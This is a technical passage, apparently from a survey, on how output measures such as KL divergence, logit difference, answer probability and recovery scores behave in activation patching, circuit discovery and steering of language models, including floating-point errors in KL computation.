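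In a second test by Jia and colleagues, KL ranked two models in the opposite order from what the researchers expected. The test used science questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so the researchers expected Qwen's answers to depend more on its reasoning. But hiding the reasoning produced a smaller KL for Qwen. They describe this as a bias in the measure and do not trace it to low entropy. Their expectation assumes that acknowledging a hint is a good sign that the reasoning determines the answer.

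A partial remedy is to compare effects only between predictions that started with similar confidence. The block-skipping study does this by sorting predictions into five groups by the original gap between the top two logits. Jia and colleagues use gradients as their main measure but keep KL as a supplement because it requires only the model's output probabilities, not its weights.

### Why the gradient is zero at the clean run

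Patching every component separately is slow because each edge requires its own run, and the graph of GPT-2 small used in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) has 32,491 edges. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It computes the gradient of the output measure with respect to every activation in one backward pass, then multiplies each gradient by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations.

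This fails for KL if we take the gradient at the clean run. Differentiating the exact formula with respect to the new logit z′(t) gives

∂KL(p ‖ p′) / ∂z′(t) = p′(t) − p(t)

In the clean run, p′ equals p, so the derivative is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to every activation is also zero. The method therefore estimates every component's effect as zero, however large the real effect is. The same problem affects Jensen–Shannon divergence, squared L2 and any other smooth distance minimized at the clean output.

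Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, pointed this out when they applied attribution patching to edges. They avoided the problem by using task-specific measures such as logit difference. Their first-order estimates were rough even with non-zero gradients, explaining only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects on a task about completing Python documentation.

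There are several ways to keep KL and still use gradients.

One can instead take the gradient in the corrupted run, where it is usually not zero because p′ differs from p. This gradient estimates how much restoring each clean activation would reduce the KL divergence from the clean output. The estimate tends to be too large because the slope flattens as the output approaches the clean one. If KL were exactly quadratic, the estimate for restoring all the activations would be twice the true reduction.

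Hanna and colleagues adapt a technique called integrated gradients. They blend the corrupted and clean input embeddings in different proportions, compute the gradient for each blend and average the results. They use five steps, the last of which is the clean input, so only the first four can contribute to the KL score.

Hanna and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with six tasks, including completing "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". On that task, the KL version found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully reproduced the model's performance, while ordinary edge attribution patching with a probability-based measure reached only about half of it. But circuits built from real patching effects didn't match the full model either, and they warned that the KL version might have scored so well because it missed important negative heads. Using KL to choose edges therefore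 doesn't guarantee a complete circuit. Researchers still use this family of methods as a baseline, for example in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

**Adding the second-order term.** The first non-zero term in the Taylor expansion of KL divergence around the clean run is ½ vᵀHv, where v is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute this term without forming H, using about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. For large changes, they split the change into smaller steps, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

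The correction was designed for measures such as logit difference. It is applied only to components whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate, which saves time. With KL, every first-order estimate at the clean run is zero, so this rule would flag every component and save no time.

One advantage of KL here is that its gradient is zero at the clean run, so its Hessian there is exactly the pullback Fisher matrix, JᵀFJ, and F follows directly from the probabilities. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) uses this to score how much each input token influences the whole prediction. The method finds the direction in the final representation that changes the prediction most, then measures how strongly each token can push the representation that way. This takes one backward pass. On two benchmarks with six models, this score and a related one for the model's confidence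 significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. However, the score ignores effects in all other directions and measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of a particular patch.

### Steering with the Fisher matrix

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations to make a chosen feature of its output more likely. The usual methods treat every direction in activation space alike, so they may also change unrelated parts of the prediction. Recent methods use KL or its Fisher form to find the vector that makes the feature more likely while changing the prediction as little as possible.

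Park and colleagues steer the final representation by adding the steering direction to its dual vector instead of to the representation itself. The dual vector is the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities. They prove that, among all representations with the same score for the chosen feature, the steered one gives the prediction with the smallest KL divergence from the original, measured as KL(original ‖ steered).

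In one example, Gemma-3-4B continues text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim is to change the next verb to the third person. Ordinary steering gives much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. The dual method moves probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to earlier layers, where most steering takes place. Let G be the pullback Fisher matrix for the chosen layer and q the direction in which the feature's score rises fastest. The method finds the activation change v that minimises ½ vᵀGv subject to qᵀv = ρ, where ρ is the required change in the score. The solution is proportional to G⁺q, where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which exists even when G has no inverse. Because the Fisher formula holds only for small changes, the method takes several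 small steps and recomputes the direction as it goes.

*FishBack* was tested on three kinds of verb ending, with every method steered to the same probability of the target form and KL measured over the tokens unrelated to the verb change. It had lower KL than each of five existing methods, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 small and 1.8 to 3.6 on the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

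These comparisons use KL to score side effects, so they favour a method designed to minimise KL. A fairer test of the Fisher matrix itself replaces G with the identity matrix and keeps the rest of the method unchanged. The full method's median improvement over that version was 1.3-fold on GPT-2 small, 1.8-fold on Llama and 2.5-fold on Qwen.

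## What do logit difference and answer probability measure?

Logit difference measures how much higher the model scores one chosen token than another, while answer probability measures how likely the model is to produce the answer. Unlike KL divergence, both show whether an intervention helped or harmed the answer. But they can give different estimates of how much a component matters, because the same change in a logit can have a large or a tiny effect on the probability.

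### Log-odds between two tokens

Since log p(t) = z(t) − log Z for every token, log Z cancels when we subtract the wrong token's log-probability from the correct one's:

z(c) − z(w) = log p(c) − log p(w) = log( p(c) / p(w) )

Logit difference is the log-odds of the correct token against the wrong one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Increasing the logit difference by 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, whatever the odds were before.

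### Adding up contributions

Take the unembedding row for "Mary" and subtract the row for "John". *For What Reason?* (2026) calls the result the logit difference direction, since the dot product of this vector with the final hidden state gives the logit difference. The final state is a sum of what the components wrote, apart from layer norm, so the logit difference is also a sum:

logit difference = constant + Σ a·x(i) / s

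Here x(i) is the vector that component i writes, s is the scale that layer norm divides by, and a is the logit difference direction, adjusted for layer norm's other fixed steps. Each term is one component's direct contribution. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses this decomposition on a model that predicts the rank of elliptic curves and finds that the attention heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

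Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes logit difference a natural unit for transformers. Suppose a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. The head then adds 1 to the logit difference on every IOI prompt, but its effect on the probability of the right name depends on the outputs of the other components.

The scale s breaks linearity because it depends on the whole vector. If removing a component shortens the vector by 10%, every remaining contribution grows by 11%. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that s varies little between inputs in trained models, so treating it as constant is usually a good approximation. This approximation fails for entropy neurons, which act mainly by changing s.

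Direct contributions also leave out a component's influence on later components. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama 3.2 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as a "good student", an "Asian student" and so on. Patching the early MLP layers had a large effect on the answers, but only the late MLP layers had any direct effect. Patching measures both direct and indirect influence, but the effects of patching separate components don't have to add up to the total effect. Later components may compensate for a lost contribution, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they replace about 70% of it.

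A head that boosts every name equally contributes nothing to the logit difference between two names. If a head adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" in the milk sentence, the logit difference stays at 2.74, while the probability of "Mary" rises from 70% to 90%. Logit difference therefore measures how likely one name is relative to the other, regardless of how likely the model is to produce a name at all.

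### The answer logit and what to subtract from it

The answer's logit is also a sum of contributions, but it needs centring to remove any common shift. The centred logit has a simple interpretation:

z(c) − z̄ = (1/V) Σ (z(c) − z(t))

This score is the average logit difference between the answer and every token in the vocabulary. A language model would almost never produce most of those tokens, so the score mostly compares the answer with implausible alternatives.

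Poonia and Jain instead subtract the mean logit of the four answer options from the correct answer's logit. They point out that a component can support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, which the correct answer's logit alone would miss. Their score is three quarters of the gap between the correct logit and the average wrong logit, so the score and the gap rank components identically.

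### Why the same logit change moves probability by different amounts

To see how probability responds to the answer logit, start from log p(c) = z(c) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to z(c) is p(c). Writing p for p(c), this gives

∂ log p / ∂z(c) = 1 − p

∂p / ∂z(c) = p(1 − p)

The slope of the answer's probability p with respect to its logit is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In each row of the table, a component adds 2 to the answer's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, so the logit difference rises by 2.

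| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.3 | 1.99 |
| 2% | 13.1% | 11.1 | 1.88 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The same contribution can thus change the probability by about one percentage point or about forty. A component's effect on probability therefore also depends on the order of removal. Suppose two components each add 5 to the answer's logit, and the model gives the answer a probability of 99.9%. Removing one component lowers the probability by 13 percentage points, and then removing the other lowers it by another 83. Whichever component we remove second looks more than six times as important as the first.

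The change in the answer's probability also depends on which logit moved. The slope of p(c) with respect to another token's logit is −p(c)p(t). In the milk sentence, a small increase in the "Mary" logit raises the probability of "Mary" 6.6 times as much as an equal decrease in the "John" logit, though both have the same effect on the logit difference.

Answer probability is the right measure of how often a model gives an answer when sampled, but it is a poor measure for dividing credit among components, because the credit each component gets depends on the baseline.

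### Saturation and thresholds

Log-probability has a slope of 1 − p with respect to the answer logit, where p is the answer's probability. It therefore follows the logit closely while the answer is unlikely and flattens as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, raising the logit further can add only about 0.01 nats. Log-probability also rises when a component boosts all the names together, so it can't isolate the choice between them.

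Accuracy changes only when the top token does, so a component can appear irrelevant because its effect is slightly too small to change that token, or decisive because it adds the last of many small contributions needed to change it.

Makelov and colleagues give a real example. They patched a single direction in the activations of GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP, swapping it between prompts that introduce the two people in opposite orders. On average, the patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but the model switched to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Three components with effects of that size would reliably change the answer. (They also argue that the model doesn't ordinarily use this direction, so even a large effect on the logit difference may say little about how the unpatched model works.)

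Heimersheim and Nanda patch successive layers of GPT-2 Medium as it completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plot several measures of the output. The answer's rank jumps around layer 15 but doesn't reflect any of the other changes. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference produces a jump in probability, then probability and log-probability level off. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a proposed circuit, when the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

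### What logit difference leaves out

Logit difference changes only when the chosen tokens' logits change relative to each other. If a patch lowers the logits of both names in the milk sentence by 10, the logit difference is still 2.74, but the probability of "Mary" falls to about 0.01%.

What the score measures also depends on the contrast token. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) compares the opening square bracket of a citation with a full stop, so its score measures the choice between citing a source and ending the sentence. Comparing the bracket with a comma would measure a different choice. In IOI, as *MIB* notes, if the wrong name is replaced with a randomly chosen one, the model only has to score the receiver's name above an unrelated name, which it could do without identifying who gave the bag to whom.

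Some tasks have no natural contrast token. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied words such as "any", which usually need a suitable context, such as a negation. "No student has liked any" is a possible start to a sentence, but "The student has liked any" is not. An earlier score compared "any" with "some", but whether the context allows "any" hardly depends on the alternative. Kumon and Yanaka therefore follow "any" alone across the two prompts, A with the negation and B without it:

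score = [log p(any, A) − log p(any, B)] − [log p′(any, A) − log p′(any, B)]

Here p′ is the probability after swapping a component's activation between the prompts. The score is high when the swap closes the gap. It requires no contrast token, but because it uses log-probabilities, it can saturate and also responds to unrelated changes in the probability of "any".

The biggest problem with logit difference is that a patch can score well by damaging the model, as Heimersheim and Nanda warned in 2024. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that makes the output more uniform reduces the wrong answer's advantage and raises the logit difference. For the pair of "shops" prompts described earlier, a patch that made all 50,257 tokens equally likely would move the logit difference from −3.20 to 0. That is 49% of the way to the clean value of 3.34, although the probability of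 "Mary" would be only 0.002%.

Researchers can guard against these faults without giving up logit difference:

- They can report the answer's and the contrast token's log-probabilities separately, which shows whether the score rose because the right answer gained or the wrong one lost.
- Several contrast tokens show whether a result depends on one of them.
- A whole-output distance, such as KL divergence, reveals large changes elsewhere in the vocabulary.

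These checks add little time, because computing a measure is much faster than running the model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many measures for each patch and trusting logit difference most where the measures conflict.

When logit difference compares sets of tokens, adding a constant to every logit can change the score. For subject–verb agreement, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a common version that adds up the logits of all the singular verbs and subtracts those of all the plural ones. If the sets contain k and m tokens, adding c to every logit changes this score by (k − m)c. Subtracting averages instead of sums restores the invariance, as does taking the log-ratio of the sets' total probabilities. Wu and colleagues use a difference of probabilities for this task, which is also invariant to the shift.

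### Recovery scores

Raw logit differences are hard to compare across prompts and models, so researchers usually convert them to the recovery score introduced earlier, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this normalisation as standard. It doesn't change the ranking of components on a single prompt, provided the clean score is higher than the corrupted one. Temperature also cancels out, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

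The zero point of the normalized logit difference varies between studies. Wang and colleagues calculated 87% for their IOI circuit by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a baseline, so zero means no preference between the names. When the baseline is the full model's logit difference on the corrupted prompt, zero means the circuit has the same preference as the model does on that prompt. In the "shops" example, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 would score 0% by the first method and 49% by the second. *MIB* instead uses the model with every component ablated as its baseline.

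Recovery scores become unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close, because any error in the numerator is divided by the small gap between them. An error of 0.1 changes recovery by 1.5 percentage points when the gap is 6.54, but by 100 percentage points when the gap is 0.1.

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, found this problem when they looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. The table shows three multiple-choice marketing questions put to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The recovery scores are calculated from unrounded values.

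| Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Recovery | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the model did better on the corrupted question than on the clean one. This makes the denominator negative, so a circuit that does worse than the full model gets a recovery above 1.

The last column is Wu and Barez's replacement:

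bounded score = 1 − min( |clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted|, 1 )

It always lies between 0 and 1 and penalises deviations in either direction. But it still divides by the same gap, so a small gap now tends to produce a score of zero instead of a huge one. It also discards the sign. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, instead reports negative recovery unchanged, because a negative value means the intervention pushed the score below the corrupted baseline.

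Wu and colleagues examined extreme scores by measuring how far recovery was from 1. On one agreement prompt, a GPT-2 small circuit with 31 edges had a distance of 0.267, but larger circuits reached about 80. Prompts with extreme values usually had a tiny clean–corrupted gap, and the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The extreme scores therefore came mainly from dividing by this small gap. They also partly reflected a real effect, because the edges left out of the circuit account for a larger share of the response on prompts where the model responds weakly.

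Another solution is to choose prompts with a large gap. *How Do LLMs Cite?* keeps only examples where the clean and corrupted runs clearly prefer opposite tokens. This reduces the noise, but the results apply only to prompts where the model clearly favors one token.

### Averaging recovery over prompts

We can calculate recovery on each prompt and average the results, or average the logit differences first and take one ratio. Let g(i) be the full model's gap on prompt i and r(i) the recovery there. The ratio of averages is

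Σ g(i) r(i) / Σ g(i)

This is a weighted average of the recoveries, in which prompts with larger gaps count more. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Prompt | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

The average of the ratios is 200%, while the ratio of the averages is 54%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same kind of discrepancy in the IOI circuit. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores than Wang and colleagues' ratio of averages, and recovery on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent.

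The choice can affect which circuit a search finds. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which studies how models compute and check arithmetic, averages per-prompt ratios and adds edges 20 at a time until the average lies between 99% and 101%. A few prompts with small gaps could make such a search stop too early or too late.

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of averages. Discovery methods usually average edge scores over prompts, so this ratio matches what those methods are meant to explain, and it is less strict where the gap is small. I would use it only when the gaps mostly have the same sign, because otherwise their sum can also be close to zero.

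Neither average shows whether a circuit works on individual prompts. If a circuit recovers 200% on one and 0% on the other of two prompts with the same gap, both averages are 100%. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts, and the middle half of the recoveries spanned up to 50 percentage points. A median and a measure of spread would show this variation.

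### How positive and negative components cancel

Cancellation can also happen within a single prompt. Suppose a model has four components that each add 2 to the logit difference and two that each subtract 2. Without these six components, the logit difference is 0.

| Components in the circuit | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 | 100% |
| Two positive | 4 | 100% |
| Four positive | 8 | 200% |
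| Two positive, two negative | 0 | 0% |

The circuit in the second row recovers 100% but omits half of the positive components and all of the negative ones. The omitted contributions add up to zero, so a signed score doesn't show that they are missing. KL divergence helps if the omitted components also affect other tokens, but not if their effects cancel across the whole output. Removing components one at a time from the full model would reveal all six, unless other components compensated for the loss.

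Negative components also occur outside IOI. Poonia and Jain identified eight heads with a strong positive effect on the correct answer and four with a strong negative effect.

*MIB* addresses this problem with two scores, both based on recovery for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. CPR is the area under the recovery curve, so it rewards circuits that raise the logit difference as much as possible. CMD is the area between the curve and 100%, so it penalises overshooting as well as falling short. *MIB* suggests CPR for finding what promotes a behaviour and CMD for explaining the full algorithm.

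The scores influence what researchers put in their circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a competition entry, the method for CPR consistently keeps positive edges because negative ones lower the score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD also penalises methods for correctly finding negative components. The last row of the table supports this objection. The circuit there has four components that matter but 0% recovery, while a circuit with only the two positive ones gets a perfect score.

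Even among circuits of the same size, a better faithfulness score doesn't guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits found by the same method and counted how often the one that performed worse had the better faithfulness score. For circuits that ACDC found on InterpBench, a benchmark of models with known circuits, this happened in 8.4% of comparisons when the evaluation replaced the parts of the model outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and in 51.9% when it replaced them with zeros.

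## How do the measures behave in floating-point arithmetic?

Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the computed value of a measure can differ from its exact value. The error matters most for components with small effects. KL divergence is especially prone to this error, but computing it directly from the logits largely avoids it. L2 adds up rounding errors over the whole vocabulary. A change in logit difference can be lost if it is smaller than the gap between neighbouring stored values.

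### Rounding and cancellation

A calculator that keeps only four significant digits stores both 2.7183 and 2.7176 as 2.718. Each stored value is within 0.02% of the true one, but subtracting them gives 0 instead of 0.0007. Numerical analysts call this cancellation. The subtraction is exact, but it removes the digits the two numbers share and exposes the rounding error they already contained.

Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the step between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. In BF16, values from 2^e up to 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−7) apart. *FoAViS* (2026) uses this rule to explain rounding problems in an image classifier.

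| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative rounding error | Step between 16 and 32 | Step between 64 and 128 | Smallest number at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000002 | 0.000008 | 1 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.0625 | 0.00006 |
| BF16 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 × 10⁻³⁸ |

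FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits. BF16 covers nearly the same range as FP32, but its rounding errors are about eight times as large as FP16's, as *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes.

### Why KL loses accuracy when the outputs are close

For a small change, each term in the KL sum is approximately

p(t) log( p(t) / p′(t) ) ≈ (p(t) − p′(t)) + (p(t) − p′(t))² / (2p(t))

The first parts add up to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. KL is the sum of the squared parts, which are much smaller than the parts that cancel.

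Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and an intervention changes these to 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms of the KL divergence are −0.00009999 and 0.00010001, which add up to 2 × 10⁻⁸. FP32 stores log-probabilities of this size in steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Each term has a weight of one half, so the computed sum can only be a multiple of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, such as −3 × 10⁻⁸, 0 or 3 × 10⁻⁸. If every log-probability is rounded correctly, the computed KL is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is plausible but 49% too high.

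Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, distinguishes two cancellations in the KL calculation. The first occurs when the code subtracts one rounded log-probability from another, and the second when it adds positive and negative terms. Fixing only the first is not enough, since small errors in the terms can still be larger than their sum. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem because it is built from two KL sums.

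Standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) analyses the rounding errors of this method, but its bounds apply to individual softmax values, not to the tiny differences between two outputs.

### How often KL code is wrong

Users of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, have reported negative KL values since 2019. The usual advice has been to set them to zero. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested PyTorch's KL functions on about 8.5 million inputs, using interval arithmetic to establish the correct answers.

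For common one-variable distributions, 86% of KL values computed in FP32 were off by at least 1% when the true KL was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. When the true KL was below about 10⁻⁹, nearly all were off by at least 1%, and almost 30% were negative. FP16 showed the same pattern at KL values about 10,000 times as large.

Language-model studies usually call a different function, kl_div, which takes probabilities or log-probabilities that softmax has already rounded. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish two errors:

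- Operator error is the difference between what kl_div returns and the exact answer for the inputs it received.
- Input-representation error is the difference between that exact answer and the KL of the original logits.

Better code for kl_div can remove only the operator error. On the test batches, the input-representation error alone was at least 1% in 40–99% of cases, depending on the configuration.

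This is why raising the precision after softmax doesn't work. In the two-token example, converting the rounded log-probabilities to FP64 preserves their errors, so the result is still 3 × 10⁻⁸. Yang and colleagues wrote a version of kl_div that rounds correctly for every input. When they used it to compare a language model with a near-lossless compressed copy, 98.8% of the per-token values were still off by at least 1%, because the FP16 probabilities were already wrong.

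Setting negative values to zero leaves inaccurate positive values unchanged. It can also bias an average upwards, because it removes errors in only one direction.

### Wrong scores in circuit discovery

Circuit discovery is particularly prone to these errors because most edges have little effect. Yang and colleagues tested auto-circuit, a library that implements ACDC's edge-deletion loop. They ablated one edge at a time and restored it after recording its KL score, so the scores didn't affect one another. They also computed each KL in FP64 from the same stored logits, and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed from this reference by more than 10%.

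| Task and model | Precision | Wrong scores | Negative scores | Top 1,000 edges recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 19% | 1,449 | 100% |
| Comparing years, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 46% | 3,271 | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | FP32 | 59% | 4,401 | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | FP16 | 81% | 3 | 96% |
| Comparing years, GPT-2 small | FP16 | 7% | 2 | 70% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | FP16 | 81% | 338 | 38% |

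The GPT-2 medium figures come from a sample of 29,999 of its 231,877 edges. In FP32, the errors affected only scores below about 10⁻⁶. They moved 84, 25 and 23 edges across a threshold of 10⁻⁶ in the three settings, but none across a threshold of 10⁻⁴. A researcher who wants only the most important edges can therefore trust the FP32 ranking, but rounding may change which edges are kept at a very low threshold.

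In FP16, the errors affected larger scores. On GPT-2 medium, 17,192 edges should have passed a threshold of 10⁻⁴, and the library misclassified 9,829 edges. The share of wrong scores doesn't predict the damage to the ranking. In the FP16 year-comparison test, only 7% of scores were wrong, but the top 1,000 lost 30% of its edges, probably because many scores were close together.

Computing KL from the logits recovered at least 99.9% of the top 1,000 in all six settings. This restores the correct ranking for the FP16 model, which may differ from the FP32 model's ranking. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median true score was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ in FP16 and 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ in FP32, so most of the FP16 effect was rounding noise from the model's own calculations. Even with KL computed accurately, the FP16 and FP32 rankings correlated at only 0.63 for both GPT-2 small tasks and 0.39 for GPT-2 medium.

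Better KL code also made little difference to the full ACDC search in half precision. At most 3.3% more edges agreed with the FP32 circuit. Each deletion affects every later decision, so a tiny difference early in the search can lead to a different circuit.

Lower precision can make the search useless. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) ran ACDC with GPT-2's weights and activations rounded to 8 bits. The results were scored on how well they separated edges in the known IOI circuit from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With KL as the measure, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.53. An edge's small contribution disappeared when the model added it to much larger values. Keeping the attention head under test in FP32 restored the score to 0.96.

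### Wrong rankings of layers

Yang and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They compressed one layer at a time to 8 bits and used the resulting KL to rank the layers by sensitivity. Engineers use such rankings to decide which layers to leave uncompressed.

The true KL values were between 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. In FP16, kl_div returned a negative average for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. With the setting that also averages over the vocabulary, it returned zero for every layer, because dividing by 151,936 tokens made the result too small for FP16. Computing KL from the FP16 logits put every pair in the right order, as did all the methods in FP32.

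The practical effect was usually small. The most common FP16 setting still gave the right eight layers to protect. In the worst case, using PyTorch's KL function for categorical distributions in BF16 gave four wrong layers and raised the compressed model's KL by 9.8%. When Yang and colleagues compressed the layers to 4 bits instead, the KL values were about 100 times as large, and kl_div misordered only one or two pairs in FP16.

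### Computing KL from the logits

Yang and colleagues' method uses differences between logits, so it never subtracts two nearly equal log-probabilities. Let z be the reference logits, z′ the logits after the intervention, and p and p′ the corresponding probabilities.

1. Convert both sets of stored logits to FP64, which adds no error, and compute p′ from z′.
2. Find the token r with the largest logit in z′. For every token, compute δ(t) = (z(t) − z′(t)) − (z(r) − z′(r)). This removes any common shift.
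3. Compute Δ = log( 1 + Σ p′(t)(exp(δ(t)) − 1) ), using the library functions expm1 for exp(x) − 1 and log1p for log(1 + x). They keep small values of x that would vanish if the code first formed a number close to 1.
4. Compute w(t) = δ(t) − Δ. This equals log p(t) − log p′(t).
5. Add up non-negative terms:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p′(t) h(w(t)), where h(w) = w·exp(w) − (exp(w) − 1)

The last step gives KL because p′(t)·exp(w(t)) = p(t). The first part of h therefore sums to Σ p(t)w(t), which is KL, and the second part sums to Σ p(t) − Σ p′(t), which is zero. Subtracting the second part leaves the total unchanged but makes every term non-negative, so large terms no longer cancel.

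The formula for h still subtracts two nearly equal numbers when w is small, so the code uses the series w²/2 + w³/3 + w⁴/8 + … in that case. In the two-token example, each token's term is about 10⁻⁸, and the two add up to the correct 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Amos derives a similar formula and describes two ways it can fail in FP32. If the outputs are far apart, an intermediate exponential can overflow even though KL is finite, and subtracting the logits can erase a tiny difference between them. Amos considers finding a simple FP32 formula without such drawbacks an open problem. Yang and colleagues prevent the overflow by combining large exponents before exponentiating, and working in FP64 avoids the subtraction error for ordinary FP32 logits.

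On a GPU, the method took 3 to 22 times as long as the ordinary PyTorch call. With BF16 logits, it took 72 milliseconds instead of 3 for 512 predictions over a vocabulary of 151,936.

Converting the logits to FP64 before softmax is simpler and often good enough. The ordinary KL formula is then accurate except for extremely small effects. Yang and colleagues found it correct to about one part in a million on pairs of outputs with a KL as low as 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

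### Errors in the gradient

The gradient of KL, p′ − p, should be zero when the two outputs are identical. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard code can return a non-zero gradient even then, because it calculates p and p′ through slightly different steps, with different rounding errors.

In one example, the reference logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the new logits differ by −10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷ and 0. Standard FP32 code made the second entry of the gradient almost three times too small and gave the third the wrong sign. Barron and colleagues correct these errors by calculating p′ − p from the logit differences, much as in the method above.

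They trained a student model that started as an exact copy of its teacher. The student should not have changed, but in BF16 the optimiser amplified the rounding errors and drove it away from the teacher. In attribution patching, KL should give scores of zero at the clean run, but such errors could make the scores slightly non-zero, and a ranking based on them would be meaningless.

Barron and colleagues also fix a problem with confident predictions. In BF16, standard code rounds the answer's probability to 1 when it exceeds about 99.6%, so its log-probability becomes exactly 0. FP32 does the same only when the remaining probability is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. An intervention that changes the answer's log-probability only within the range that gets rounded appears to have no effect.

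### Offsets and the noise in L2

Adding the same constant to every logit is harmless in exact arithmetic, but it can make the stored logits less precise. GPT-2's typical offset is around 110 according to Kim's figures, and BF16 values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. Centring the logits after the model has stored them can't restore the lost precision.

We can estimate the resulting noise in L2. Assume that every logit has the same step size and that the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over half a step in either direction. The difference between two rounded logits then has an error variance of step²/6. Adding this up over the vocabulary gives

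L2 noise ≈ step × √(V/6)

| Format | Estimated noise, logits between 64 and 128 | Estimated noise, logits between 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 46 | 2.9 |
| FP16 | 5.7 | 0.36 |
| FP32 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |

These are estimates for GPT-2's vocabulary, not measurements. Raising only the logit of "Mary" by 1 gives an L2 distance of 1, which would be undetectable against a noise level of 46.

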